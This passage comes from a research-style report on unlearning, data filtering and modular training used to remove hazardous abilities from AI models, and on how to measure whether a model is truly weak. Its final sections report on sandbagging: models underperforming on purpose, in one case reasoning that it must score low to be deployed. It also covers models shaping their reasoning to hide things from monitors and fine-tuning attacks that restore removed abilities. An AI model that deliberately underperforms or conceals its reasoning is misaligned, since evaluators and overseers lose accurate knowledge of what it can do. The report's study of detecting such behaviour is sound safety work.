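| Editing internal vectors | 42.9% | 94.0% |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% |

LOCUS removes the most hazardous knowledge while preserving the most other ability, though its lead over the vector-editing method is fairly small. The edited model still keeps more than a third of its original advantage over random guessing, which would score 25%. In recovery tests, its hazardous score rose more slowly than with the other methods but still substantially. Das and Roy describe this as increased resistance, not deletion.

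The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. LOCUS removes broad subjects and mostly measures the result with multiple-choice questions, while Proud and Fram looked for individual facts and for programs that run. They also compared some of their edits with edits in random places, and the same control would strengthen the evidence for LOCUS.

SCALPEL, by Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, makes very small edits without locating anything beforehand. It adds to each weight matrix a correction of the form $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ has only $r = 2$ columns and $A$ only two rows. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, the correction is built from 8,192 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Training shrinks the gap

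$$\log p(\text{right answer}) - \log p(\text{wrong answer})$$

until the model can't tell the answers apart. At the same time, it keeps the correction's effect on ordinary text close to zero.

Fu and colleagues removed five abilities, including translation, common sense and moral reasoning, one at a time from a model with about a billion weights. Accuracy on the target ability fell by 20 to 43 points, while average accuracy across 24 different abilities started at 50% and ended between 47% and 50%. Perplexity barely changed. On one of the five tasks, a comparison method that located important parts of the model and added noise to them removed less of the ability and raised perplexity from 11 to 210.

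This selectivity is impressive, but Fu and colleagues designed SCALPEL to study where abilities are located in a model, and their main experiments don't test whether a removed ability can be recovered. A model that has learned to rate two answers equally may still contain information about which is right, much as a password-locked model still has its hidden ability.

### Training against a simulated attacker

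Tamper-resistant training is an attempt to make the recovery test part of the unlearning. In one common version, the software attacks a copy of the model by fine-tuning it on the forget set, measures how much of the ability returns, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less. It repeats these steps many times while also training the model on the retain set.

Papers that propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the defences do much worse when other researchers attack them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best defences in these outside tests resisted several hundred fine-tuning steps, compared with dozens for ordinary unlearning. Methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.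 One likely reason for the worse results in outside tests is that each defence is trained against a narrow class of attacks, and outsiders can use others.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) deals with an attacker who has only some of the removed material. Its method divides that material, called the forget set, into parts and removes them in stages. The first stage removes part one while deliberately keeping the others, the second removes parts one and two while keeping the rest, and so on. Each stage is meant to create a separate block on the knowledge, so that relearning one part doesn't restore everything. This made several unlearning methods more resistant to relearning.

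### Distilling the model into damaged weights

The most durable removal so far comes from copying an unlearned model's behaviour into different weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that changing a model's behaviour isn't enough to remove an ability durably. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically the same. When they then trained both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A network trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

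A developer doesn't normally have a model that never saw the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher instead. The student copies what the teacher does and mostly fails to pick up the ability hidden in the teacher's weights. To avoid starting from nothing, their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

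$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.020 and a noise value of 0.050 give $0.008 + 0.003 = 0.011$. More damage makes the ability harder to recover and the repair more expensive.

| Experiment | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models with about 100 million weights, strongest setting | 60–80% of retraining from scratch on filtered data | About as hard to retrain as a model that never saw the material |
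| Gemma-2-2B, milder setting | Distillation on 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining | Relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but MMLU fell by about 4.9% |

The strongest setting saves less compute than it first appears to, because Lee and colleagues compare numbers of training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. For a teacher and student of equal size, this adds about a third to the computation, raising the 60–80% figure to roughly 80–107%. The larger practical saving is in labelling, because UNDO needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires checking all of it. On Gemma, where UNDO used little compute, some other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability.

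Unlearning adds little compute for a developer already planning to distil a smaller model. But the small models that take the least compute to train start from pieces of the large model's weights, and those pieces may carry the removed ability with them. Lee and colleagues got their best results by starting from random or heavily damaged weights, so a developer would have to test whether reusing the large model's weights gives the same protection.

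### Removing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that even if a model contains no information about an ability, an attacker may not need much training to restore it. They measure information by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help you predict another.

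In a simplified version of their counterexample, a network computes a number $\phi$, which is 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and then outputs $w\phi$. With $w = 1$, the network is always right. If the developer sets $w$ to 0, the output is always 0, so someone who tests only the output would find no sign of the ability. But the network still computes $\phi$, and one training step on one example can move $w$ back to 1.

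Recovery time can also depend on how the weights are scaled. Attention multiplies queries by keys, so doubling all the query weights and halving the key weights leaves the model's answers the same but changes how quickly each set of weights moves in later training. Rosati and colleagues rescaled a model with 6.9 billion weights in this way, without removing anything, and then retrained it on biology questions. The rescaled model took 225 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 125 without rescaling. A version pretrained on data with biology text filtered out took 150. Rescaling can either speed up or slow down recovery, so it doesn't protect a model.

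This is a problem for recovery tests that only count training steps. A model can look resistant because of how its weights happen to be set, and a different attack would avoid that obstacle. Removing information may still be useful, but a guarantee against recovery would also have to limit how quickly training can change the model.

### Why neighbouring abilities go too

Even a perfectly durable method would work only if the unwanted ability could be clearly separated from the ones to keep, and often it can't be. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand how the program handles memory and what happens when an input is longer than expected. A defender needs that understanding to repair the flaw and an attacker needs it to exploit the flaw, so only the last steps differ. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the abilities that may be too closely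 connected to separate. OpenAI uses refusals to separate the two in GPT-6 Astra, but separating them in the weights is much harder.

Biology has the same difficulty. Scientists use modified viruses to deliver gene therapy, and some of the knowledge this requires would also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. RMU kept general knowledge of biology and computer science but removed introductory virology and basic computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* concluded that RMU removes too much. The researchers didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

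Das and Roy measured this overlap inside their models. If $\theta_i$ are the angles between the $r$ directions used for hazardous questions and the space of directions used for other abilities, the overlap is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \cos^2\theta_i,$$

which is 0 if nothing is shared and 1 if everything is. They found values between 0.19 and 0.32. That leaves room for selective removal, but not for removal without side effects. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU on similar grounds, because it pushes all of a layer's features in one random direction even though different kinds of knowledge overlap there.

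How bad this is depends on how specific the dangerous knowledge is. One commenter on Casper's post hoped that bioweapons knowledge is a small cluster, separable from the rest of expert biology. Another pointed out that a model could work out how to attack a computer from ordinary textbooks, none of which is dangerous by itself. In that case, the forget set would have to include the textbooks.

A model can also get missing knowledge from documents it is given. Casper and colleagues describe a model with almost no knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answers. Removing facts therefore protects less when a model can search the web, although a model that lacks the knowledge may search less well, as a novice usually does compared with an expert. Proud and Fram suggest targeting the connections between steps rather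 than individual facts, because a dangerous project needs many steps in the right order and the facts often have good uses.

### Is it worth making recovery more expensive?

No change to a model's weights can make a removed ability impossible to recover, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. Proud and Fram therefore define success as making recovery as difficult as possible without destroying useful skills. This is a reasonable goal because many people who might misuse a model have little money, skill or patience.

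Such an attack still takes very little computing power or money, however. Suppose an attacker needs 500 steps of 16,000 tokens each to restore an ability in a model with 8 billion weights. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per weight per token, that takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, or six and a half minutes on a machine that sustains $10^{15}$ per second. Pretraining a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens takes almost two million times as much computation. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, but they note that nobody knows how big, and attacks that work with unrelated text avoid it.

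Unlearning is more useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Users can't retrain the model or round its weights, so the removal only has to withstand prompts, different question formats and documents that users supply. If the classifiers around the model miss a request, the model may still be unable to answer it. The protection is much weaker if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or a thief copies the weights.

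For open-weight models, Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning alone is not enough to make the safety case today. They worked with small models and harmless skills, and every test of this kind covers only the attacks that somebody tried. One of their plans is to train models so that what they learn about a dangerous subject goes into weights that the developer can later remove.

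## What must be decided before training for an ability to be absent or removable?

A developer who wants a model to lack an ability can keep the relevant text out of its training data, or make the model store what it learns from that text in separate weights that can be deleted later. The developer has to choose before pretraining, because applying either method to a finished model means repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage. But both methods do much better than unlearning when testers try to recover the ability.

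### Leaving out documents

The simplest kind of data filtering scores every document in the pretraining text and drops those about the unwanted subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) did this for text about biological threats. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. The best defences added after training had lasted several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them.

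By the usual estimate, this attack takes $6 \times 6.9 \times 10^9 \times 3 \times 10^8 = 1.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or about three and a half hours on a machine that sustains $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second. Computing power is still not much of an obstacle, but the attacker also needs roughly 3,000 novels' worth of text about biological threats.

Filtering whole documents throws away a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Removing everything it flagged meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

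### Leaving out single tokens

A document filter can also miss dangerous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. The developers of GPT-2 trained it on English documents, yet it picked up some basic French from short quotations in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to produce models that knew little medicine but still knew biology. The filtering went as follows:

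1. They ran sample texts through an existing model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal vectors into thousands of simpler features. They picked out about 600 features that responded to medical content.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then added neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the label covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
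3. They trained a much smaller and cheaper classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole pretraining text.
4. During pretraining, they either let the model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

The largest models had 1.8 billion weights. After filtering, they scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their science and humanities scores hardly changed, and their biology scores fell slightly. In free-form answers to health questions, one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

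Rathi and Radford summarise the effect as a compute slowdown,

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(\ell)},$$

where $C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, $\ell$ is its loss on medical text, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}(\ell)$ is what an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest models, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents.

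A model with 1.8 billion weights and 20 training tokens per weight takes about $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs to train. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with $5.6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. At 20 tokens per weight, that unfiltered model would have about 22 million weights. No model in the experiment was that small, so the exact figure of 7,000 apparently depends on extending a trend line. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because many other ways of weakening a model work less well on larger models.

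Rathi and Radford retrained the models on medical articles until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. Models filtered by removing whole documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model that had gone through RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal vectors, and models filtered by replacing single tokens needed 13 times as many. Filtering therefore makes the ability harder to restore, but the figure of 7,000 doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computation to restore it.

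One objection to filtering is that a model may have to know a subject in order to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The models trained on data with tokens replaced refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many ordinary ones. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The token-filtered models can probably tell subjects they have been trained on from ones they haven't. They were worse at telling two medical subjects apart, so a developer couldn't easily train them to refuse one and discuss the other.

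Labelling mistakes are a bigger problem. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but then the model gets somewhat worse at everything.

### Giving an ability its own weights

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants to give virologists a model that knows virology, and the public one that doesn't, has to train two models. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, can produce both from one training run.

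In ordinary training, every piece of text can change every weight. The backward pass works out each weight's effect on the loss, called its gradient $g$, and the software moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing adds a mask $m$ that depends on the text $x$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m(x)\, g,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $g = 0.3$, a weight of 0.50 moves to 0.47 if the mask is 1 and stays at 0.50 if the mask is 0. By setting the mask to 0 for most of the network whenever the text is about virology, the developer makes the remaining weights learn the virology.

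The original version applied its masks to the signals that travel backwards between layers, which also disturbed the gradients of weights that were supposed to learn normally. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all the gradients as usual and then delete the ones they don't want, a method they call selective gradient masking (SGTM). In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology.

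| Text | Weights in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the second row of the table prepares the network for this by making it work without those weights.

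In the third row, biology in unlabelled text can change any weight, but once the reserved weights have started to specialise in a subject, further text about it mostly changes those same weights, even without a mask. Shilov and colleagues measured this absorption in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the part to remove. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. This leak got smaller as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million weights.

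They then retrained the Wikipedia models until they predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was as hard to undo as the strictest filter, and its models kept more knowledge of neighbouring sciences. It made training on other subjects about 5% less efficient. However, the models were very small, and biology made up almost 4% of their training text, which is probably far more than the share of dangerous material in a real dataset.

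### Modules that a developer can switch off

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this to several subjects at once. For each subject, their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons to every feed-forward block. They trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each of the four modules had about 49 million weights.

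When the model trains on a virology paper, the general weights and the virology module together predict the next token. The software always updates the virology module but updates the general weights only half the time. When the model trains on general text, the general weights run and are updated as usual. In a fifth of these cases, one randomly chosen module also runs and is updated, which trains the general weights to work both with and without modules.

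The output of a block is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the general part, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. The general part always has $m_1 = 1$. To remove virology, the developer sets that module's $m_i$ to 0 or deletes its weights from the file.

Developers must compromise on how often training on the special subjects updates the general weights. In a smaller test, never updating them allowed the cleanest removal but made the model worse at the subjects it was supposed to keep. Always updating them improved performance on those subjects, but much of the unwanted knowledge remained after the module was removed.

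### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure ability with a compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls during training. The ratio for a modified model is then

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{modified}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})},$$

where each $\ell$ is a model's final loss on the subject, and $L^{-1}$ turns a loss into the number of steps the ordinary model took to reach it. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.5 on virology. If the modified model has a loss of 2.8, and the ordinary model passed 2.8 at step 12,000, the ratio is $12{,}000 / 20{,}000 = 0.6$.

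A good result is a ratio near 1 for what the model should keep and a low ratio for what it should lose. These ratios are averages for a model with 26 million weights, trained to write children's stories, with four topics in modules. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that Roland and colleagues applied after training.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
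|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

One of the removable topics was alien encounters. Given the start of a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring sound outside, the ordinary model continued with a spaceship in the backyard, while the GRAM model, with its alien module off, wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

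Roland and colleagues' ratio of 0.77 isn't comparable to Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown, though it looks much weaker. The ratio is based on a comparison with an earlier point in the training of a model of the same size, while the slowdown is based on a comparison with much smaller models. The general stories also give the model most of the grammar and vocabulary that an alien story needs. Still, an ordinary model is fairly good three quarters of the way through its training, so a ratio like this doesn't show that an ability is gone in practice.

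### Results on larger models

The 800-million-weight model closely matched the separately filtered models. Its ratio on general text stayed near 1 whichever modules were on. Its virology ratio was about 0.98 with the virology module on. With the module off, the ratio fell about as low as a filtered model's. To test recovery, Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. But this was a mild attack, using about 600 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attacker to recover some of the ability even from a filtered model.

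Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Removal was more effective in larger models, as measured by the compute ratio, and the removed abilities were harder to recover. They suspect that small models improve at virology text mostly by learning general language, which other text also teaches, while large ones also learn the virology itself. However, they point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A developer who wants to keep models below a fixed level of danger would therefore need removal to improve faster than the models do. The evidence is weaker for the two largest sizes because each had only one training run.

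GRAM mainly saves computation during training. The researchers compared five versions of the model: one with no special subjects and four with one each. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version, while GRAM produces all five in one run, using a fifth of the computation. The modules also work in combinations that the researchers never trained, which gives $2^4 = 16$ versions.

GRAM also provides something close to gradual control, which pruning and noise lack. An operator can multiply a module's output by any number between 0 and 1. As Roland and colleagues raised this number, performance on the module's subject rose steadily to the level of an ordinary model, and performance on general text stayed the same. Each module takes up only about 100 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a developer could publish the general part of the model and keep back the modules that unlock the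 other abilities.

A simpler alternative did almost as well. The researchers trained a model on filtered text only, froze it, and then trained a small set of added weights on each special subject. This also needs a filter before pretraining, but not a new training method. It performed worse when several of the added sets were active at once, and it depended more on good labels. When the researchers hid half of the labels in a test with 400-million-weight models, GRAM's average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the added weights. However, they hid the labels at random, and a real classifier is more likely to miss the same kind of text every time.

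All these results measure how well a model predicts text, which may not match what it can do for someone who asks it for help. The researchers don't know whether the separation survives fine-tuning, and they haven't tested GRAM at the scale of the leading models. Some abilities may also overlap too much for any method to separate. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has nevertheless pointed to the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, according to *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, which did most of the work.

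### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7

Developers have started to limit hacking abilities in models they release. In April 2026, Anthropic said that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it had experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities more than its other abilities. Judging such an experiment requires a version of the same model trained without the change.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI made that comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, Kimi K3.

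This was probably a much weaker intervention than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training. Unless Moonshot had already filtered K3's pretraining text, K3.1 Pro started with K3's knowledge of hacking, and the filter only limited what later training added. That training also covered hundreds of other fields and improved the model's programming, which helps with hacking too.

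How much the drop matters depends on the attack. The filtered version failed twice as often, 19% of the time instead of 9.5%. If an attack needed five such successes in a row, and each were independent, the chance of completing it would fall from 61% to 35%. An attacker who could try each step twice would lose little, succeeding at each step 96% of the time instead of 99%.

Outside tests show how quickly general progress can outweigh a drop like this. NIST reports that when the US government tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the model never got as far as running its own code on the target in 41 attempts. K3 was still ahead of the open-weight model that had been best at such tasks in June. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising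 attacks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. In June, Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Five months later, anyone could download a model that did as well on these tests, even though its developer had tried to hold it back.

Moonshot's stated aim was the more modest one of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It seems to have met that aim, because stronger closed models already existed. But this standard allows open-weight models to become more dangerous with every generation, as long as closed ones stay ahead. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, and it says this gap has broadly held.

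The filtering still made the model weaker than it would otherwise have been, apparently with little harm to its programming ability, and it gives defenders a little more time to fix their software. On Moonshot's test, though, the delay was less than one model generation. Anyone with enough computing power could also give the downloaded model the practice that Moonshot left out, and the 90.5% score suggests what they might gain.

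### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

As with unlearning, a filtered model can still get the missing knowledge from the prompt or a web search. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM. Rathi and Radford add that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples in the prompt, or from the few that slip through the filter, so filtering could become less effective for models larger than any tested so far.

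In an online discussion of GRAM, someone asked whether it would still help once models can keep learning or work out missing knowledge for themselves. Roland and colleagues answered that it would, because a user might have to supply millions of tokens of virology. That would take computing time, and the developer of a closed model could notice and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a model that doesn't already know an answer has to reason through it at length in writing, which gives a monitor more to catch.

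Neither argument helps with an open-weight model, because its users can run it without a monitor. Filtering then protects mainly against people who don't know which documents to look for or can't tell good ones from bad. Filtering may work better for skills that need practice than for facts. A textbook in the prompt can supply a missing fact, but it probably can't replace the thousands of attempts at breaking into test systems that a model would otherwise make during reinforcement learning.

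## How weak must a model be to be safe, and how can its weakness be measured?

Each of these methods weakens a model by some amount. The developer then has to decide whether the model is weak enough to be safe, and check that the weakness is real.

### Is there a level that is both safe and useful?

The optimistic argument starts from the fact that every AI system fails at some tasks. Taking over a country involves many steps that running a paperclip factory doesn't, such as defeating an army, so a developer can make those steps harder without hurting the factory much. Limits on time, budget and task size all help. For example, a system that stops after a day can't spend twenty years quietly preparing. If every new limit lowers the chance of disaster, a developer can keep adding limits until the harmful plan is beyond the system's ability but the useful work isn't.

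Let $c$ be a model's capability, $U$ the least capability that makes it useful for a job, and $D$ the least capability with which it could do serious harm under the limits in place. The model is then both safe and useful if

$$U \leq c < D.$$

Throttling lowers $c$. Limits on time or network access raise $D$, but many of them also raise $U$. For example, a system that gets one minute per task can't carry out a long plot or plan a drug trial.

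Critics reply that planning, programming and persistence make a model both useful and dangerous, so $U$ may be close to $D$ or even above it. This depends heavily on the job. A spelling checker can be far too weak to hurt anyone, while a model that runs a research programme by itself may have no safe level. The 2015 "genie" post proposed finding a safe level by starting low and working upwards, which works only if such a level exists.

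Finding software flaws is a good test because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the same ability helps defenders and attackers. This means $U$ and $D$ can't be far apart for the search itself.

However, GPT-6 Astra's critical rating for cybersecurity is based on more than finding flaws. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Unlike reviewing one file of code, such an attack requires a long series of successes. Suppose throttling lowers a model's success rate from 90% to 60%, both for spotting a flaw and for completing one step of an attack. It would then miss four flaws in ten instead of one, but its chance of completing a ten-step attack without a mistake would fall from 35% to 0.6%.

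There seems to be a usable gap for attacks that a model carries out alone, but it is much smaller when a skilled person uses the model, because that person can check each step, try again and do the hardest parts. A reviewer that misses four flaws in ten is also a poor defence against attackers with a better model.

### Trust, customers and competitors

Some weaknesses are an advantage. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, points out that people trust each other partly because of what they can't do. Most people can't fully control what their faces reveal, or become somebody else after five years of friendship. A company might likewise prefer a human accountant to a more capable AI if it could be sure that the human, but not the AI, was unable to hack its accounts. Grace suggests that AI may already be too good at smooth lying, switching personas and hacking.

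OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how well models can control their written reasoning. Testers told models to follow an odd rule as they reasoned, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI prefers low scores, because a model that can shape its reasoning at will may also be able to hide things from a monitor that reads it.

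Customers compare models on the work they need done, so a developer who weakens a model may lose them to one who doesn't. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra over cyber concerns but still intended to release it. OpenAI restarted a large, paused reinforcement learning run on 28 August and released Astra six days later. To prepare for the release, it strengthened refusals, classifiers and monitoring, which leave the model's abilities in place.

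Lawsuits and regulation give developers a reason to weaken their models, but they can also reward a developer for making a model only look weak. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers have a growing incentive to understate what their models can do to avoid restrictions. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests.

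### What a low score can mean

A model may score low because it lacks an ability, because it has the ability but doesn't show it, or because the testers failed to bring it out. Only a lack of the ability makes the model safe, since a user with a better prompt or a little training data may bring out an ability that the test missed.

Let $s(e)$ be the model's score with elicitation method $e$. An attacker can choose from every feasible method, $E$, while testers only try a smaller set, $T$. Apart from luck,

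$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \leq \max_{e \in E} s(e).$$

A test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do. One success proves that the model can do a task, but a failure only shows that the methods in $T$ didn't work. OpenAI describes its own tests of Astra as a lower bound, and notes that fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more capability. Showing that a model is weak requires an upper bound, which no practical test strictly provides.

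OpenAI approximates one in its biology tests by counting every refusal as a success. It compares the results with thresholds based on human experts' scores. On the virology questions, for example, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and the threshold of 31% is about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
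| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

On the last test, Astra got 38 of 60 questions right and refused or only partly answered another 16. Whether it is above the threshold depends entirely on how it would have answered those 16. The adjustment is a sensible precaution, but it can't correct for deliberately wrong answers.

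### What a convincing test needs

To show that a model is weak, a developer should test the same ability in several formats, because a model that can't state a fact may still answer a yes-or-no question about it correctly. The developer should also give the model the tools a determined user could supply, and enough reasoning tokens and turns that adding more no longer improves its score.

Rare successes are easy to miss. If a model fails $n$ independent attempts in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

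$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

In the US government's tests, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target in all 41 attempts. If those attempts were independent, its true success rate could be as high as 7%. At that rate, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

The recovery test needs a stated training budget, since enough training can restore any ability. Reporting that the score stayed below 30% after 5,000 steps on 100 million tokens of relevant text, even at the most effective of ten learning rates, would be a stronger claim than reporting that the ability did not return. The right budget depends on the expected attacker, whose resources may range from fifty dollars to a national laboratory. Testers should also use more than one kind of training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that when models have been trained to hold back, reinforcement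 learning can fail to restore an ability that fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovers.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Strategic underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. Teun van der Weij and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2024 by showing that prompts or fine-tuning could make language models do badly on chosen tests and normally on others. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one of their prompts, which told a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model then gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer.

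In a later experiment, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half of its answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that developers set up deliberately from sandbagging that comes from a model's own learned objectives. It also found that a model's attention heads work together in consistently different ways when the model is sandbagging than when it is answering honestly.

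A policy of reducing the capabilities of any model that scores too high could lead models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) tests this with a made-up safety assessment. The model reads a note stating that it has answered ten questions correctly so far, and that developers will remove the sabotage abilities of any model that gets more than ten right. Testers can compare its answers with and without the note. Without such a comparison, sandbagging is hard to detect because testers may not know how well the model could have done.

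Psychologists have a test for people who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 10 would be more than three standard deviations below that, so the person must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in a particular position rather than avoid the right ones. If the right answers are evenly spread across the four positions, a model that always chooses option A scores about 25%, the same as one that knows nothing.

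### Adding noise to expose a hidden ability

Tice and colleagues had the idea of damaging a model slightly to see whether it improves. Random noise in the weights should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model, the noise may disrupt whatever makes it hold back before it disrupts the ability itself. They tried about 100 noise levels, each with five random sets of noise, and calculated

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

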